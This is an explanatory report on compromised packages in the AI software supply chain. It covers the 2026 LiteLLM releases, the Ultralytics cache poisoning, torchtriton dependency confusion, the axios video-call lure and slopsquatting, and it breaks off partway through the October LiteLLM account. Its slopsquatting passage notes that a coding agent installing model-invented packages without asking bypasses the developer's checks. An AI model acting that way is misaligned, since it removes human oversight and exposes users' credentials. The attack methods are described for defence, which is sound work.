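# Compromised software packages in AI systems: hijacked dependencies, single maintainers, and how organisations respond

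## What AI software installs and who can change it

Developers build most AI software out of code that other people wrote and gave away. This code comes in packages, which are named and numbered bundles that others can install. Public registries host them, including the Python Package Index (PyPI) for Python, the main language of AI work, and npm for JavaScript. A compromised release is a new version of a legitimate package that an attacker has published with malicious code added. A machine that installs it can run the attacker's code with its owner's permissions. Since 2022 attackers have got malicious code into packages from across the AI field, including a dependency of the machine-learning library PyTorch, the computer-vision package Ultralytics and, twice in 2026, LiteLLM, which lets a program call models from many companies through one interface.

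### One command, seventy-two packages

A developer can install LiteLLM without having heard of it. DSPy, a framework for building agents and other programs on top of language models, needs LiteLLM to run, so LiteLLM is a dependency of DSPy. When a developer installs DSPy with a single command, the installer also fetches LiteLLM and its dependencies, which may have dependencies of their own. A dependency that comes in through another dependency is called transitive, and most of the packages installed are of this kind. According to the project page of *dspy-lite*, a variant that replaces LiteLLM with a much smaller package and makes the numerical library numpy optional, an ordinary DSPy install includes 72 packages and the variant includes 30.

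The installer has to settle on a version of every one of them. With pip, Python's standard installer, the process runs like this:

1. pip gets the list of DSPy versions from PyPI. The developer named no version, so pip takes the newest.
2. pip reads the dependency list inside that DSPy release. Each entry has a package name and usually a version rule. Suppose the entry for LiteLLM is `litellm>=1.80`, meaning version 1.80 or anything later.
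3. pip gets the list of LiteLLM versions, drops those that break the rule and takes the highest number left.
4. pip reads LiteLLM's own dependency list and does the same for each entry there. These rules can be just as loose: a 2025 version of the project file from BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM, asks for `openai>=1.68.2` and `httpx>=0.23.0`.
5. Once every rule has a version that satisfies it, pip installs the lot.

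Step 3 doesn't check a release's age or who uploaded it. The rule sets a minimum version but no maximum, and the publisher picks the version number. Going by the upload times in FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, the same command on March 24, 2026 would have installed the clean LiteLLM 1.82.6 at 10:30 UTC, the malicious 1.82.7 at 10:45 and the malicious 1.82.8 at 10:55. pip sometimes falls back to older versions when two packages' requirements conflict, as the sample output in pip's *Dependency Resolution* shows, but a malicious release need not conflict with anything.

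By default, pip keeps an installed copy of a package if it already meets the version requirement. Machines that start with no packages installed, such as a new laptop or a build server that reinstalls everything on each run, are therefore the most likely to fetch a release that is minutes old.

Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, a company that makes AI research tools, got a compromised version of LiteLLM on his laptop without typing an install command. His code editor started a plugin that depended on LiteLLM. According to the log in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), version 1.82.8 reached PyPI at 10:52:19, and his laptop began downloading it at 10:58:37 as part of a set of 77 packages. His own project on the same laptop also used LiteLLM, but it capped the version below 1.77.3, and that copy stayed at the harmless version 1.70.4.

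### Who can publish a new version

A package's maintainers look after its code and can usually publish new versions. They often do so with a publishing token, a secret string that lets its holder upload to the registry. The registry cannot distinguish a maintainer from a thief who has the token. Many projects use a release pipeline, an automated system that tests, builds and publishes the package, so the pipeline also needs access to a publishing credential. After the March attack, LiteLLM explained that all the steps in its release pipeline shared one environment. One of those steps ran a security scanner that attackers had already compromised.

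A package on the registry can differ from its source code on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. Neither malicious version of LiteLLM had a corresponding GitHub release. Mozilla.ai's blog post *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) notes that the source on GitHub was clean the entire time, so a company that audited only the source would have found nothing wrong.

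In *22 posts tagged "supply-chain"*, the programmer Simon Willison describes everyone with publishing rights to any package in a dependency tree as part of a network of potential ways for an attacker to get in. For the DSPy install, that means the maintainers of 72 packages, plus anyone who can access their tokens or pipelines. A developer who installs DSPy trusts all of these people, but pip doesn't list them.

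Leaving a package out of an AI system removes the package's maintainers from the network of people who can change that system. In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of `mistralai`, the package that the AI company Mistral offers for calling its models. LiteLLM can also call Mistral's models, but its *Security Update* on the attack reported no impact, because LiteLLM sends requests directly to Mistral without using the package.

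### How many packages accepted the malicious versions

The day after the March attack, FutureSearch published a search of PyPI's public data for every package that lists LiteLLM as a dependency. It found 2,337 packages, of which 2,054 (88%) had version rules at the time that allowed the malicious versions.

| Rule for LiteLLM | Example | Packages | Share | Allowed 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
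| None | `litellm` | 283 | 12% | Yes |
| Minimum only | `litellm>=1.80` | 1,388 | 59% | Yes |
| Maximum, set too high to help | `litellm>=1.0,<2.0` | 383 | 16% | Yes |
| Maximum below 1.82 | `litellm>=1.0,<1.82` | 74 | 3% | No |
| One exact version | `litellm==1.80.0` | 209 | 9% | No |

The 88% is a share of packages, not of infected machines. A weekend project counts as much as a framework with millions of downloads. A loose version rule did harm only if someone made a fresh install during the exposure window, while the registry was still distributing the malicious versions. Anyone installing from a lock file, which fixes exact versions in advance, was safe whatever the rule.

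In another respect, the count is too low because it covers only direct dependents. Apache Airflow (2026), a widely used scheduler for data jobs, warned its users that its Google add-on depends on Google's AI Platform package with the evaluation option, which includes LiteLLM. The add-on itself does not mention LiteLLM, so a search for packages that do will miss it.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) compares downloads of the malicious versions with LiteLLM's normal rate of roughly 1,700 installs a minute, and concludes that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installs were fetching the latest version. That share is well below 88%, presumably because many finished applications specify exact dependency versions even when the libraries inside them do not.

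Library authors have a decent reason for writing loose version rules. A Python environment normally holds only one version of a given package, so if one framework requires an exact version of LiteLLM and another requires a later one, nobody can install the two together. A user of the agent framework CrewAI reported this problem in a forum post, *crewAI: Update LiteLLM dependency*. CrewAI had fixed LiteLLM at one version, which conflicted with other agent frameworks, and the user asked for a looser rule.

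Version ceilings can also block security fixes. After the March attack, the maintainers of one agent toolkit capped LiteLLM at 1.82.6, as recorded in the release notes *Pins litellm<=1.82.6 to supply chain attack*. The cap was sensible that week, but if left in place it would have kept out version 1.84.0, in which LiteLLM fixed a security flaw of its own, listed in a public catalogue as CVE-2026-48710.

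### Compromised releases, accidental flaws and fakes

That flaw was an accidental vulnerability, a coding mistake that does no harm until an attacker finds it and works out how to use it. The remedy is to upgrade. A compromised release contains harmful code that someone added on purpose, and the attacker needs no further break-in. In March 2026, people installed such code by upgrading. The public vulnerability database OSV distinguishes between the two. Its entry for both 2026 attacks on LiteLLM, *MAL-2026-2144* (2026), classifies them as "Embedded Malicious Code".

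Most malware on PyPI is cruder than this. PyPI reports that it usually arrives as a brand-new package, often with a name one typo away from a well-known one, and that developers create 700 to 800 new projects there every day. In slopsquatting, a newer variant that Willison also records, an attacker registers a package name that language models make up when they write code, then waits for someone to install it. Checking the name carefully protects developers from look-alike packages but not from a compromised release, which has the correct name.

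AI systems can also be compromised through model files, because some of the formats used to distribute a trained model's weights can carry code. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a critical flaw in PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1 that let a malicious weights file run code when a program loaded it. The PyTorch package itself was genuine, and the attacker's code would have come from the model file.

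That paper mainly covers accidental vulnerabilities, and it gives a fair idea of how loosely LLM projects manage their dependencies. Liu and colleagues took 52 open-source LLM repositories from GitHub, used the import statements to identify each one's packages, and matched those packages against a commercial database of known flaws. They found 482 packages, 94 of which ship with Python itself. About 60% of the packages appeared in only one repository each, and only 11% appeared in more than ten. The packages had 890 known vulnerabilities, 71% of them in TensorFlow, Django and Ansible. Half the flaws had gone undisclosed for more than 56 months, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general.

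In the paper's headline result, 75.8% of the LLM projects with a dependency file (25 of 33) allowed at least one vulnerable version, although the paper's description of its sample puts the number with such files at 30. Liu and colleagues counted a loose rule as vulnerable if any version in its range had a known flaw, even where pip would have picked a newer, repaired one. They did not measure malware, and they acknowledge that they did not test whether a project ever runs the flawed part of a package. The repositories date from 2021 on average, so they represent the code published alongside models better than the agent products of 2026.

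In the study, 19.8% of rules that named an exact version pointed to one with a known flaw, while 28.5% of loose rules allowed one. Naming an exact version would have kept out the compromised LiteLLM 1.82.8, but it also keeps old flaws in place until somebody changes the number. Only nine of the 52 repositories had ever merged a change that dealt with a vulnerability.

### Why attackers go after AI packages

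AI applications hold a lot that is worth stealing, and LiteLLM holds more than most because companies use it to call many model providers. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that the firm uses it to balance quality, speed and cost across a wide range of providers, and CrewAI relies on it to reach more than 100 providers beyond the few it supports directly. Each provider issues a secret key and bills the key's owner. LiteLLM needs a key for every provider it calls, so a thief who breaks into it can take them all. LiteLLM also comes as a gateway, a server shared by a whole organisation. Its documentation describes a master key for the gateway and a database that stores keys and spending records.

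AI software is usually installed on machines that can also access cloud credentials. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code in the March releases searched for passwords to Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud accounts, database passwords, and the keys that administrators use to log in to servers. Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) argues that build servers are the most valuable target because they often hold an organisation's most powerful credentials and run the installer on every build. This is consistent with what Comet, whose tool for monitoring AI applications depends on LiteLLM, found when it checked more than 50 of its code repositories and every developer's machine. Two automated workflows had installed a malicious version, but no laptops were affected.

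An attacker who gains access to a cloud account used to train or serve models can use it to rent expensive processors and profit from them without stealing any data. The compromised Ultralytics releases of December 2024 ran a cryptocurrency miner.

Comet says LiteLLM is downloaded 95 million times a month and lists eight packages that depend on it directly, including DSPy, CrewAI and the web-browsing agent Browser-Use. That list is partly out of date, because CrewAI's current documentation describes LiteLLM as an optional extra that users add only if they want one of the less common model providers.

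AI packages are also updated often. LiteLLM went from version 1.82 in March 2026 to 1.107 in October, nearly one minor version a week, with smaller releases in between. The packages with known flaws in Liu and colleagues' study had a median of 155 versions each, compared with 40 in the earlier study of Python packages. New model features arrive constantly and developers want them quickly, so a new LiteLLM release on a Tuesday morning did not look unusual.

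## How attackers gain the power to publish

A registry accepts a new version from anyone who holds a valid credential for the package. Attackers steal those credentials, get a project's own release pipeline to publish for them, or take over a maintainer's account or computer. Some attackers need no stolen credentials because they register a package name that other people's installers already request.

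### Stolen publishing tokens

A stolen publishing token works from any computer until someone revokes it, and developers sometimes leave tokens where others can find them. The makers of DogWifTool left a GitHub token inside the program file they gave to users, and an attacker extracted it. Filippo Valsorda's *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) traces 18 compromises, including this one, back to the attacker's first unauthorised access.

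In five of the 18 cases, according to Valsorda, a professional open-source maintainer, the attacker first ran code in a project's automated workflows and then stole a long-lived credential. The attackers behind the March releases of LiteLLM also appear to have stolen their token from a pipeline.

Until the summer of 2026, a PyPI token also let its holder add files to old releases. Someone who stole a token could have added a malicious file to a version that people had trusted for years. Pinning that exact version would not have blocked the file unless the pin also checked file hashes. PyPI now rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old. Seth Larson, who works on security for the Python community, announced the change in a post that Willison quotes, and said he knew of no one who had used this method.

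### Ultralytics: publishing through the project's own pipeline

The Ultralytics package runs the YOLO family of computer-vision models. It had 61 million downloads by December 2024 (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024, *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*). The project released versions through GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated workflows. Each workflow has a file that lists its steps and the event that triggers it.

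One such event is a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. Anyone with a GitHub account can open one on a public project. GitHub's ordinary pull-request trigger gives an outsider's proposal few rights. A second trigger, `pull_request_target`, runs the workflow with the project's own privileges, even when an outsider wrote the proposal's title, branch name and contents. Ultralytics used `pull_request_target` in a workflow for formatting code.

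The attack went as follows:

1. On December 4, 2024, a GitHub user called openimbot opened two draft pull requests. The name of the branch holding the proposed changes contained commands.
2. The formatting workflow copied the branch name straight into a command line, and the machine ran the attacker's commands. Nobody at Ultralytics had to accept the proposal.
3. Those commands fetched a script that, according to the security company Snyk, copied GitHub tokens and other secrets and poisoned the build cache. GitHub Actions uses this cache to keep files from one run for the next, and a project's workflows can share it.
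4. The release workflow later loaded the poisoned files from the cache and built version 8.3.41 with a cryptocurrency miner inside.
5. The release workflow uploaded the result to PyPI with its own valid credential.

The attacker therefore did not have to change the release workflow or log in to PyPI for this first release. The attacker added the miner during the build, so the source code on GitHub looked clean. Setting the formatting workflow to read-only would not have blocked this method. Valsorda found that GitHub gives even a read-only workflow a token that can write to the shared cache, unless the workflow uses the ordinary pull-request trigger.

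Version 8.3.41 of the Ultralytics package was uploaded to PyPI at 20:51 UTC on December 4, according to the internal PyPI log reproduced in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024). Users noticed that the package didn't match the code on GitHub, and one reported that the new version was using 100% of a processor. Google's hosted notebook service, Colab, banned some users for what looked like abuse. The release was removed from PyPI at 09:15 the next morning, after more than 12 hours. At 12:47 the pipeline published 8.3.42, which also contained the cryptocurrency miner and stayed up for an hour.

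Ultralytics then published two clean versions, 8.3.43 and 8.3.44. About 36 hours after the removal of 8.3.42, the attacker released 8.3.45 and then 8.3.46, this time by uploading them directly. Ultralytics had already adopted Trusted Publishing, in which the registry gives a named pipeline a short-lived credential in place of a stored token. But nobody had revoked an older token, which the workflow could still read. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* suggests this token dated from before the switch. The new uploads lacked attestations, the signed records that the pipeline normally produced, which helped investigators see that the attacker had bypassed the pipeline.

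Version 8.3.45 sent the machine's environment variables, which often include passwords and keys, to a public web service for collecting test data. It contained no miner. Schulz and colleagues could read the service's logs. The attacker had used the free tier, which stored only the first 100 requests to each address, and the address for Linux machines filled up in 43 seconds. Of its 100 requests, 44 came from GitHub Actions, so the malicious release was already running in automated build and test jobs. Schulz and colleagues believe the attacker was surveying potential victims before releasing 8.3.46, which mined cryptocurrency only on Linux.

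Glenn Jocher, the chief executive of Ultralytics, called the attack sophisticated. William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, a security company that helped build PyPI's attestation system, disagreed in comments that Gooding quotes. Woodruff wrote that the attacker had used a ready-made script for a known weakness, and that researchers had documented this kind of entry point since at least 2021. The same Ultralytics component had contained the same type of flaw earlier in 2024.

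Woodruff's argument is stronger. Another researcher, Adnan Khan, had already described cache poisoning in detail and used it to reach deployment secrets in projects including Google's Angular. The second pair of releases took even less skill, because they required only a token that should no longer have worked. Woodruff also thought Ultralytics was "very lucky" that the attacker had done nothing worse than mining.

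Four other cases in Valsorda's survey began with a workflow that an outsider could trigger:

- At Nx, a JavaScript build tool, attackers injected commands through the same trigger and took a token for publishing to npm.
- Kong Ingress Controller, which manages network traffic, had already fixed its vulnerable workflow, but the old version survived on a neglected branch. The workflow accepted only trusted users, and the attacker got past that check by impersonating Dependabot, GitHub's automatic update service.
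- The attack on Rspack, another JavaScript build tool, came through a workflow in a related project that ran a stranger's code when someone commented on a pull request. It led to a maintainer's token.
- At spotbugs, a tool for finding bugs, a workflow ran a stranger's code and gave up a token. The attacker used it to reach another project and eventually took over `tj-actions/changed-files`, a ready-made workflow step.

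The last case spread so far because projects usually refer to ready-made steps by a version label, which the step's owner can move to different code at any time. An attacker who controls the label gets into each workflow that uses it the next time that workflow runs, even if nobody upgrades.

Valsorda advises projects to stop using `pull_request_target` altogether, even if that means losing some convenient automation. PyPI also recommends avoiding it, and avoiding shared caches in any job that builds or publishes a package.

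### Phishing for a maintainer's login

A phisher needs a maintainer's email address and a convincing copy of a login page. In September 2025, owners of packages written in the programming language Rust received emails from rustfoundation.dev, a domain the Rust Foundation does not own. The senders claimed that attackers had broken into crates.io, Rust's package registry, and asked the owners to log in to limit the damage. According to the Rust Blog's *crates.io phishing campaign* (2025), there was no sign of a break-in, and the senders seemed to be after the owners' GitHub credentials.

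A similar email, headed "Update 2FA Now", fooled a maintainer of `debug` and `chalk`, two small and very widely used JavaScript packages. This maintainer already had two-factor authentication (2FA), a second check on top of the password, using short codes from an app. The codes don't protect against this attack because a fake page can collect the current code along with the password and pass both to the real site before the code expires. Phishers also tricked the maintainers of `eslint-config-prettier` on npm and `num2words` on PyPI with requests to verify an account or an email address.

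A passkey doesn't work on a fake login page, because it is a secret stored on the user's device that the device will use only at the real site's address. Valsorda wants every professional maintainer to use passkeys or an equivalent for their other accounts as well as the registry. An attacker who gets into a maintainer's email or domain registrar account can often use it to reset the others.

### Axios: a fake company and a video call

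Jason Saayman is the lead maintainer of axios, the most popular JavaScript library for sending web requests, with over 100 million downloads a week. In mid-March 2026, someone contacted him posing as the founder of a company. *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes at length from a post-mortem in which Saayman explains that the attackers had copied the founder's likeness and the company.

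The attackers invited Saayman to a Slack workspace with the company's branding. Its channels contained LinkedIn posts, and its members seemed to include the company's staff and other open-source maintainers. He then joined a Microsoft Teams call with what looked like a group of people. During the call, he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He assumed it had to do with Teams and installed the missing item. It was a remote access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control the machine, and it gave the attackers his npm credentials.

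On March 30 the attackers published `plain-crypto-js`, a new package with a harmless-sounding name. At 00:21 UTC on March 31 they published axios 1.14.1, which listed a malicious version of `plain-crypto-js` as a dependency. At around 01:00 they did the same with axios 0.30.4, for people on the older series. npm runs a package's installation script automatically, so installing either version of axios was enough to run the attackers' code.

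People outside the project noticed the compromise at around 01:00 and began filing reports on the axios GitHub page, which the attackers deleted using Saayman's account. At 01:38 another axios contributor, DigitalBrainJS, opened a proposal to mark the releases as deprecated, told the community about the deleted reports and contacted npm directly. npm removed both versions at 03:15, nearly three hours after the first had appeared. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026) report in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* that the attackers had also changed the email address on the npm account to one of their own.

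Larsen and colleagues at Google's threat intelligence group attribute the attack to UNC1069, their label for a group linked to North Korea that has stolen for profit since at least 2018. They base this on similarities between the backdoor the attack installed and an earlier one, and on overlaps in the servers and network connections used in the attack. Datadog Security Labs considered the attack unrelated to the LiteLLM compromise a week earlier because the methods did not match.

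On the day of the attack, Willison thought a leaked long-lived npm token looked like the cause. That was sensible given the public evidence, since the malicious versions had no matching GitHub release, but a hijacked computer can look exactly the same from the outside. Only Saayman's account revealed the two weeks of preparation.

### The campaign against Rust developers

On August 20, 2026, attackers published a malicious version of `arrayref`, a popular Rust package. As in the axios attack, they made it depend on a malicious package of their own. They also steered new users towards the malicious version of `arrayref` by yanking recent good versions. Yanking lets an owner withdraw a faulty release, and the installer then skips that release when it picks a version for a new project.

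A report about the malicious dependency reached the Rust security team at 07:15 UTC, the same minute that attackers published the compromised `arrayref`. At 07:34 and 07:37 they published compromised releases of two more packages by the same author, `internment` and `append-only-vec`. The team deleted all three releases, restored the yanked versions and locked the author's account. The releases had been online for 86 to 107 minutes. Goregaokar (2026) writes in *Supply chain attack on arrayref* that somebody had probably compromised the package author's computer or credentials.

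Four weeks later, the crates.io team warned of a continuing campaign against members of the Rust project and owners of popular packages. *Be alert* (Harvey, 2026) describes much the same approach as the one that caught Saayman. An attacker proposes a video call about a job, a project or a contract. On the call, the target is told to install a supposedly missing audio component, or finds a command on the clipboard ready to paste and run. The companies involved are new, with LinkedIn profiles that look convincing at a quick glance.

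Willison says the attackers used this trick against the owner of `arrayref`. Neither Rust post makes that link. *Rust Team Members and Popular Crate Owners Targeted via Video Calls* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the techniques match those of North Korean attackers, but that it is unclear whether the calls are part of earlier campaigns against Rust.

Passkeys help less here than against a fake login page, because the maintainer logs in to the real site and the attacker's program is already on the same machine. Harvey advises maintainers to set up the call themselves, on a platform they already use, so that the attacker has no excuse to ask them to install anything.

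### torchtriton: the same name in two places

In December 2022, an attacker got malicious code into PyTorch's "nightly" builds, which contain the latest development version, without accessing any of the project's accounts or computers. PyTorch kept these builds on its own package index, along with a dependency called `torchtriton`. The project had never registered that name on PyPI, so anyone else could register it there.

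Somebody uploaded a package to PyPI under the name `torchtriton`, which PyTorch already used for a package on its own index. When users installed PyTorch's nightly build, pip found both packages and took the one from PyPI. PyTorch explained that the public index takes precedence over a project's own. Security researchers call this dependency confusion. It works on any organisation that hasn't reserved its private package names on the public registry, as long as its installers check both registries.

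PyTorch learned of the malicious package at around 16:40 GMT on Friday, December 30. It told anyone who had installed the nightly build on Linux through pip since December 25 to uninstall it immediately. The stable version of PyTorch was unaffected. The package's malicious program ran only when code imported `triton`, which PyTorch does not do by default.

When it ran, the program collected the computer's name, the username, the environment variables and the system's list of user accounts. It also read the Git settings, up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory and the contents of the folder that holds SSH keys, which people use to log in to servers. It skipped files of 99,999 bytes or more, but keys are far smaller than that. It sent the data out disguised as encrypted DNS queries, which computers use to look up the addresses of websites.

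PyTorch withdrew the nightly packages that depended on `torchtriton` and renamed the dependency `pytorch-triton`. This time it registered a dummy package under the new name on PyPI, so that nobody else could claim it. It also asked PyPI to delete the malicious version and give PyTorch ownership of the old name.

Wiz (2022) reports that the person who uploaded the package later denied any malicious intent and said they had deleted the data. Researchers sometimes register unclaimed names to prove that the weakness exists. But a harmless demonstration only needs to show that the code ran, and this program took private keys. Anyone affected still had to replace their keys because no one could check that the data had been deleted.

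### Names that language models invent

Slopsquatting also depends on an unregistered name, but the name comes from a language model. A model writes code by predicting what is likely to come next, and package names tend to follow patterns. If many real packages combine the name of a service with a word such as "client" or "utils", the model can produce a combination that sounds right but that nobody has published. The model cannot check whether the package exists unless it can look the name up in a registry.

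When a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, the mistake does little damage until somebody registers the name, because the installer reports that there is no such package. An attacker can find names worth registering by asking a model the same sort of questions a developer would. The attacker needs a free registry account and a model that repeats its mistakes.

Seth Larson, who announced PyPI's 14-day rule, coined the name "slopsquatting". Checking the registry exposes an invented package name only until someone registers it. After that, a developer has to check who published the package, how long it has existed and whether the real service's documentation mentions it. A coding agent that installs packages without asking gives the developer no chance to make these checks.

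### Eighteen compromises and their causes

Valsorda collected every compromise of an open-source project he could find from 2024 and 2025, to test his impression that a few causes account for most of them. He left out packages that were malicious from the start and name-confusion attacks such as torchtriton. He sorted the remaining 18 cases by how the attacker first got in.

| First way in | Cases | Examples |
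|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 5 | `debug` and `chalk`, `num2words` |
| Workflow that outsiders could trigger | 5 | Ultralytics, Nx |
| Leaked long-lived credential | 2, plus 3 uncertain | DogWifTool |
| Maintainer or owner handed over control | 2, plus 1 uncertain | XZ Utils, polyfill.io |
| Expired domain or abandoned username | 1 | MavenGate |

The rows add up to 19 because one uncertain case, `lottie-player`, appears in two of them. Valsorda lists Dependabot impersonation as a second cause in the Kong case.

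The ranking could easily change. When Willison summarised the survey in October 2025, it had four workflow cases and three handovers. In April 2026 Valsorda learned more about the spotbugs attack and moved it from handovers to workflows, which put workflows level with phishing. One of the five phishing cases is the rustfoundation.dev campaign, and it is unclear whether that fooled anyone. The three uncertain token leaks are guesses from incomplete reports, and the axios attack also looked like a token leak until Saayman explained what had happened.

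The 18 attacks are not a random sample, because they are the ones that somebody noticed and wrote about. Even in a random sample of that size, five cases would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 10% and 53%. The survey therefore doesn't establish whether phishing is more common than leaked tokens. It does show that the same few mistakes recur in unrelated projects, and that most of them have known remedies.

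Valsorda singles out three defences: phishing-resistant logins, not handing control to strangers, and avoiding workflow triggers that give outsiders' input the project's privileges. Together they address how attackers first got in for at least 12 of the 18 cases. They probably would not have prevented the axios compromise, in which attackers took over the computer of a maintainer who still controlled the project.

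## The two compromises of LiteLLM in 2026

Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM on March 24 and October 21, 2026. In March they stole a publishing token and uploaded the files themselves. The company behind LiteLLM then rebuilt its release pipeline to prevent a repeat, but in October an attacker used the new pipeline to build, sign and publish a malicious version. Each attack relied on a leaked credential that still worked.

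### What a LiteLLM server holds

A program that uses LiteLLM writes every request in OpenAI's format. LiteLLM supports more than 100 models. It converts each request for the model the program has chosen and returns the answer in one standard form. According to its documentation, LiteLLM can also retry requests and switch to another copy of a model when one fails.

*LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, explains that a company's LiteLLM gateway stores its provider keys centrally and controls each team's access and spending. Teams can use the models without seeing the keys.

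This is safer than giving every developer a copy of every key, but it puts all the keys in one place. Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* lists the provider keys stored in LiteLLM among the things the October malware stole.

### March: from a security scanner to PyPI

The March attack began with Trivy, an open-source scanner for known security flaws in software. On March 19, a group calling itself TeamPCP took control of `aqua-bot`, an account that Trivy's developers used for automated jobs, and published a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), the group also pushed its code to 75 of the 76 version labels on Trivy's GitHub workflow step. Projects set to use an old version of that step could therefore run the attackers' code on their next scan, much as in the `tj-actions/changed-files` attack.

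LiteLLM's pipeline ran the Trivy scanner in the same environment as its publishing step. PyPI traces the attack to an API token that leaked through Trivy. The attackers used the token to upload version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on March 24 and version 1.82.8 about 13 minutes later.

*LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise*, by the security company NetSPI, gives a different account, in which the attackers took over a core maintainer's GitHub account and used the release pipeline. The attackers do seem to have had access to LiteLLM's GitHub, because BoostSecurity found "teampcp owns BerriAI" in a repository's description. But PyPI's explanation better fits LiteLLM's findings that the uploads had bypassed its pipeline and that nobody had added malicious code to the main source.

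The malicious LiteLLM releases came five days after the Trivy hijack. LiteLLM's chief executive, Krrish Dholakia, apologised in a thread titled *Tell HN* on the forum Hacker News and named Trivy as the likely origin. One user asked why LiteLLM hadn't replaced its credentials after the Trivy attack. Another replied that the latest Trivy attack had become public only the day before, so anyone who took an evening off could have missed it. A third pointed out that the hijacked GitHub step had been in the news since March 19, and that only the news about Trivy's Docker images dated from March 23.

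The third user's dates are hard to dispute, but reading the news was not enough. Someone at LiteLLM also had to realise that a scanner could read the publishing token, which is easy to overlook when the scanner is there for security. Replacing the token would then have taken minutes.

A bug in version 1.82.8 exposed the attack. This version included a startup file, which Python runs every time it launches. The file launched another copy of Python to run the malware, and that copy ran the startup file too. The copies multiplied until the laptop of Callum McMahon, the FutureSearch engineer, ran out of memory, and he traced the problem to LiteLLM. Version 1.82.7 had no startup file, so the theft might have gone unnoticed for longer if the attackers had stopped there.

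FutureSearch's discovery led to a public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page, but automated accounts flooded the thread with spam, which made it harder for users to find out which versions were dangerous. The next day, Schaumann (2026) sent the official advisory to a widely read security mailing list under the subject line *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, which mentioned only one of the two dangerous versions.

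### How long the March releases were available

PyPI, LiteLLM and FutureSearch give three different figures for the exposure window. PyPI and FutureSearch also give different download counts.

| Source | Exposure window | Downloads | Downloads per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | over 119,000 | about 780 |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 | about 1,020 |
| LiteLLM | about 40 minutes | no figure | no figure |

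PyPI's account of the window is the most credible because PyPI imposed the quarantine itself and breaks the time down: 1 hour 19 minutes from the upload to the first report, then 1 hour 12 minutes to the quarantine. If the upload was at 10:39, the first of 13 user reports arrived at about 11:58 and the quarantine began at about 13:11. A window of 40 or 46 minutes would have closed before anyone reported the package through PyPI.

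The two download counts can both be right if FutureSearch counted only the first part of the window. That would leave about 72,000 downloads for the remaining 106 minutes, or about 680 a minute. The download rate would have fallen by a third, which is plausible once warnings were circulating.

LiteLLM's security notice includes user-contributed scripts that search a company's automated jobs for the malicious versions. By default, they check jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44 UTC. According to PyPI's timeline, the malicious versions stayed available for almost half an hour after that, so the default search could miss some installs. LiteLLM's written advice is more cautious and covers installs up to 16:00, by which time PyPI had deleted the files.

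PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs were fetching the latest version rests on its download count. The calculation goes like this:

1. People normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week. A week has 10,080 minutes, so that is roughly 1,500 to 2,000 installs a minute, and PyPI uses 1,700.
2. The malicious versions had about 119,000 downloads in 152 minutes, or about 780 a minute.
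3. Dividing 780 by 1,700 gives 46%. With the low and high ends of the normal rate, the answer is 53% or 39%.

The reasoning is that installs fixed to an older version kept downloading that version during the attack, so downloads of the new versions must have come from installs that accepted the latest. PyPI calls these installs unpinned, but they include those with a loose version rule as well as those with none.

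The estimate is rough because it compares late morning to early afternoon on a Tuesday in Europe with an average over the whole week, including nights and weekends. If LiteLLM is downloaded more than average at that time, the true share is lower. Applying FutureSearch's rate instead would give 60% for the first 46 minutes. Security researchers also download malicious packages to study them, though probably not tens of thousands of times. The true figure could easily be a third or two thirds, but it can't be close to zero. A new release of a popular package therefore reaches a large share of its users almost at once.

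Download counts also don't measure the number of victims. One busy build server can download the same release dozens of times in an hour, while a company with an internal copy of PyPI may download a file once and install it on hundreds of machines. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of automated pipelines. The first number is plausible, but the second is larger than PyPI's total download count for those releases, so it makes sense only if it includes pipelines that installed from internal copies or that the attackers could reach with stolen credentials.

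The same Trivy leak led to malicious releases of `telnyx`, a package from a communications company. They stayed available even longer, for 3 hours 42 minutes, although reports from trusted users triggered an automatic quarantine.

Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP.

### October: a master key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM published updates about the October attack while it was still investigating, and some of them were wrong. One early theory, which *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* records, was that the attacker had found developers' GitHub tokens in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server exposed to the internet. Two days after the attack, the company replaced these updates with a full account. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, describes the following steps:

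1. **The leaked key.** On May 27, someone at LiteLLM added a configuration file to a public GitHub repository. It contained the master key to the company's installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running AI agents that write code and propose changes on GitHub. Staff quickly noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation. They never revoked the master key.
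2. **The owner's token.** On October 10, the attacker used the key to enter the agent platform. Inside was a GitHub token that the agents used to propose changes. It belonged to the account that owned LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation, and it had that account's full powers.
3. **Two engineers' tokens.** The attacker added workflows to internal repositories and used them to copy the secrets available there. These included GitHub tokens from two engineers with maintainer rights.
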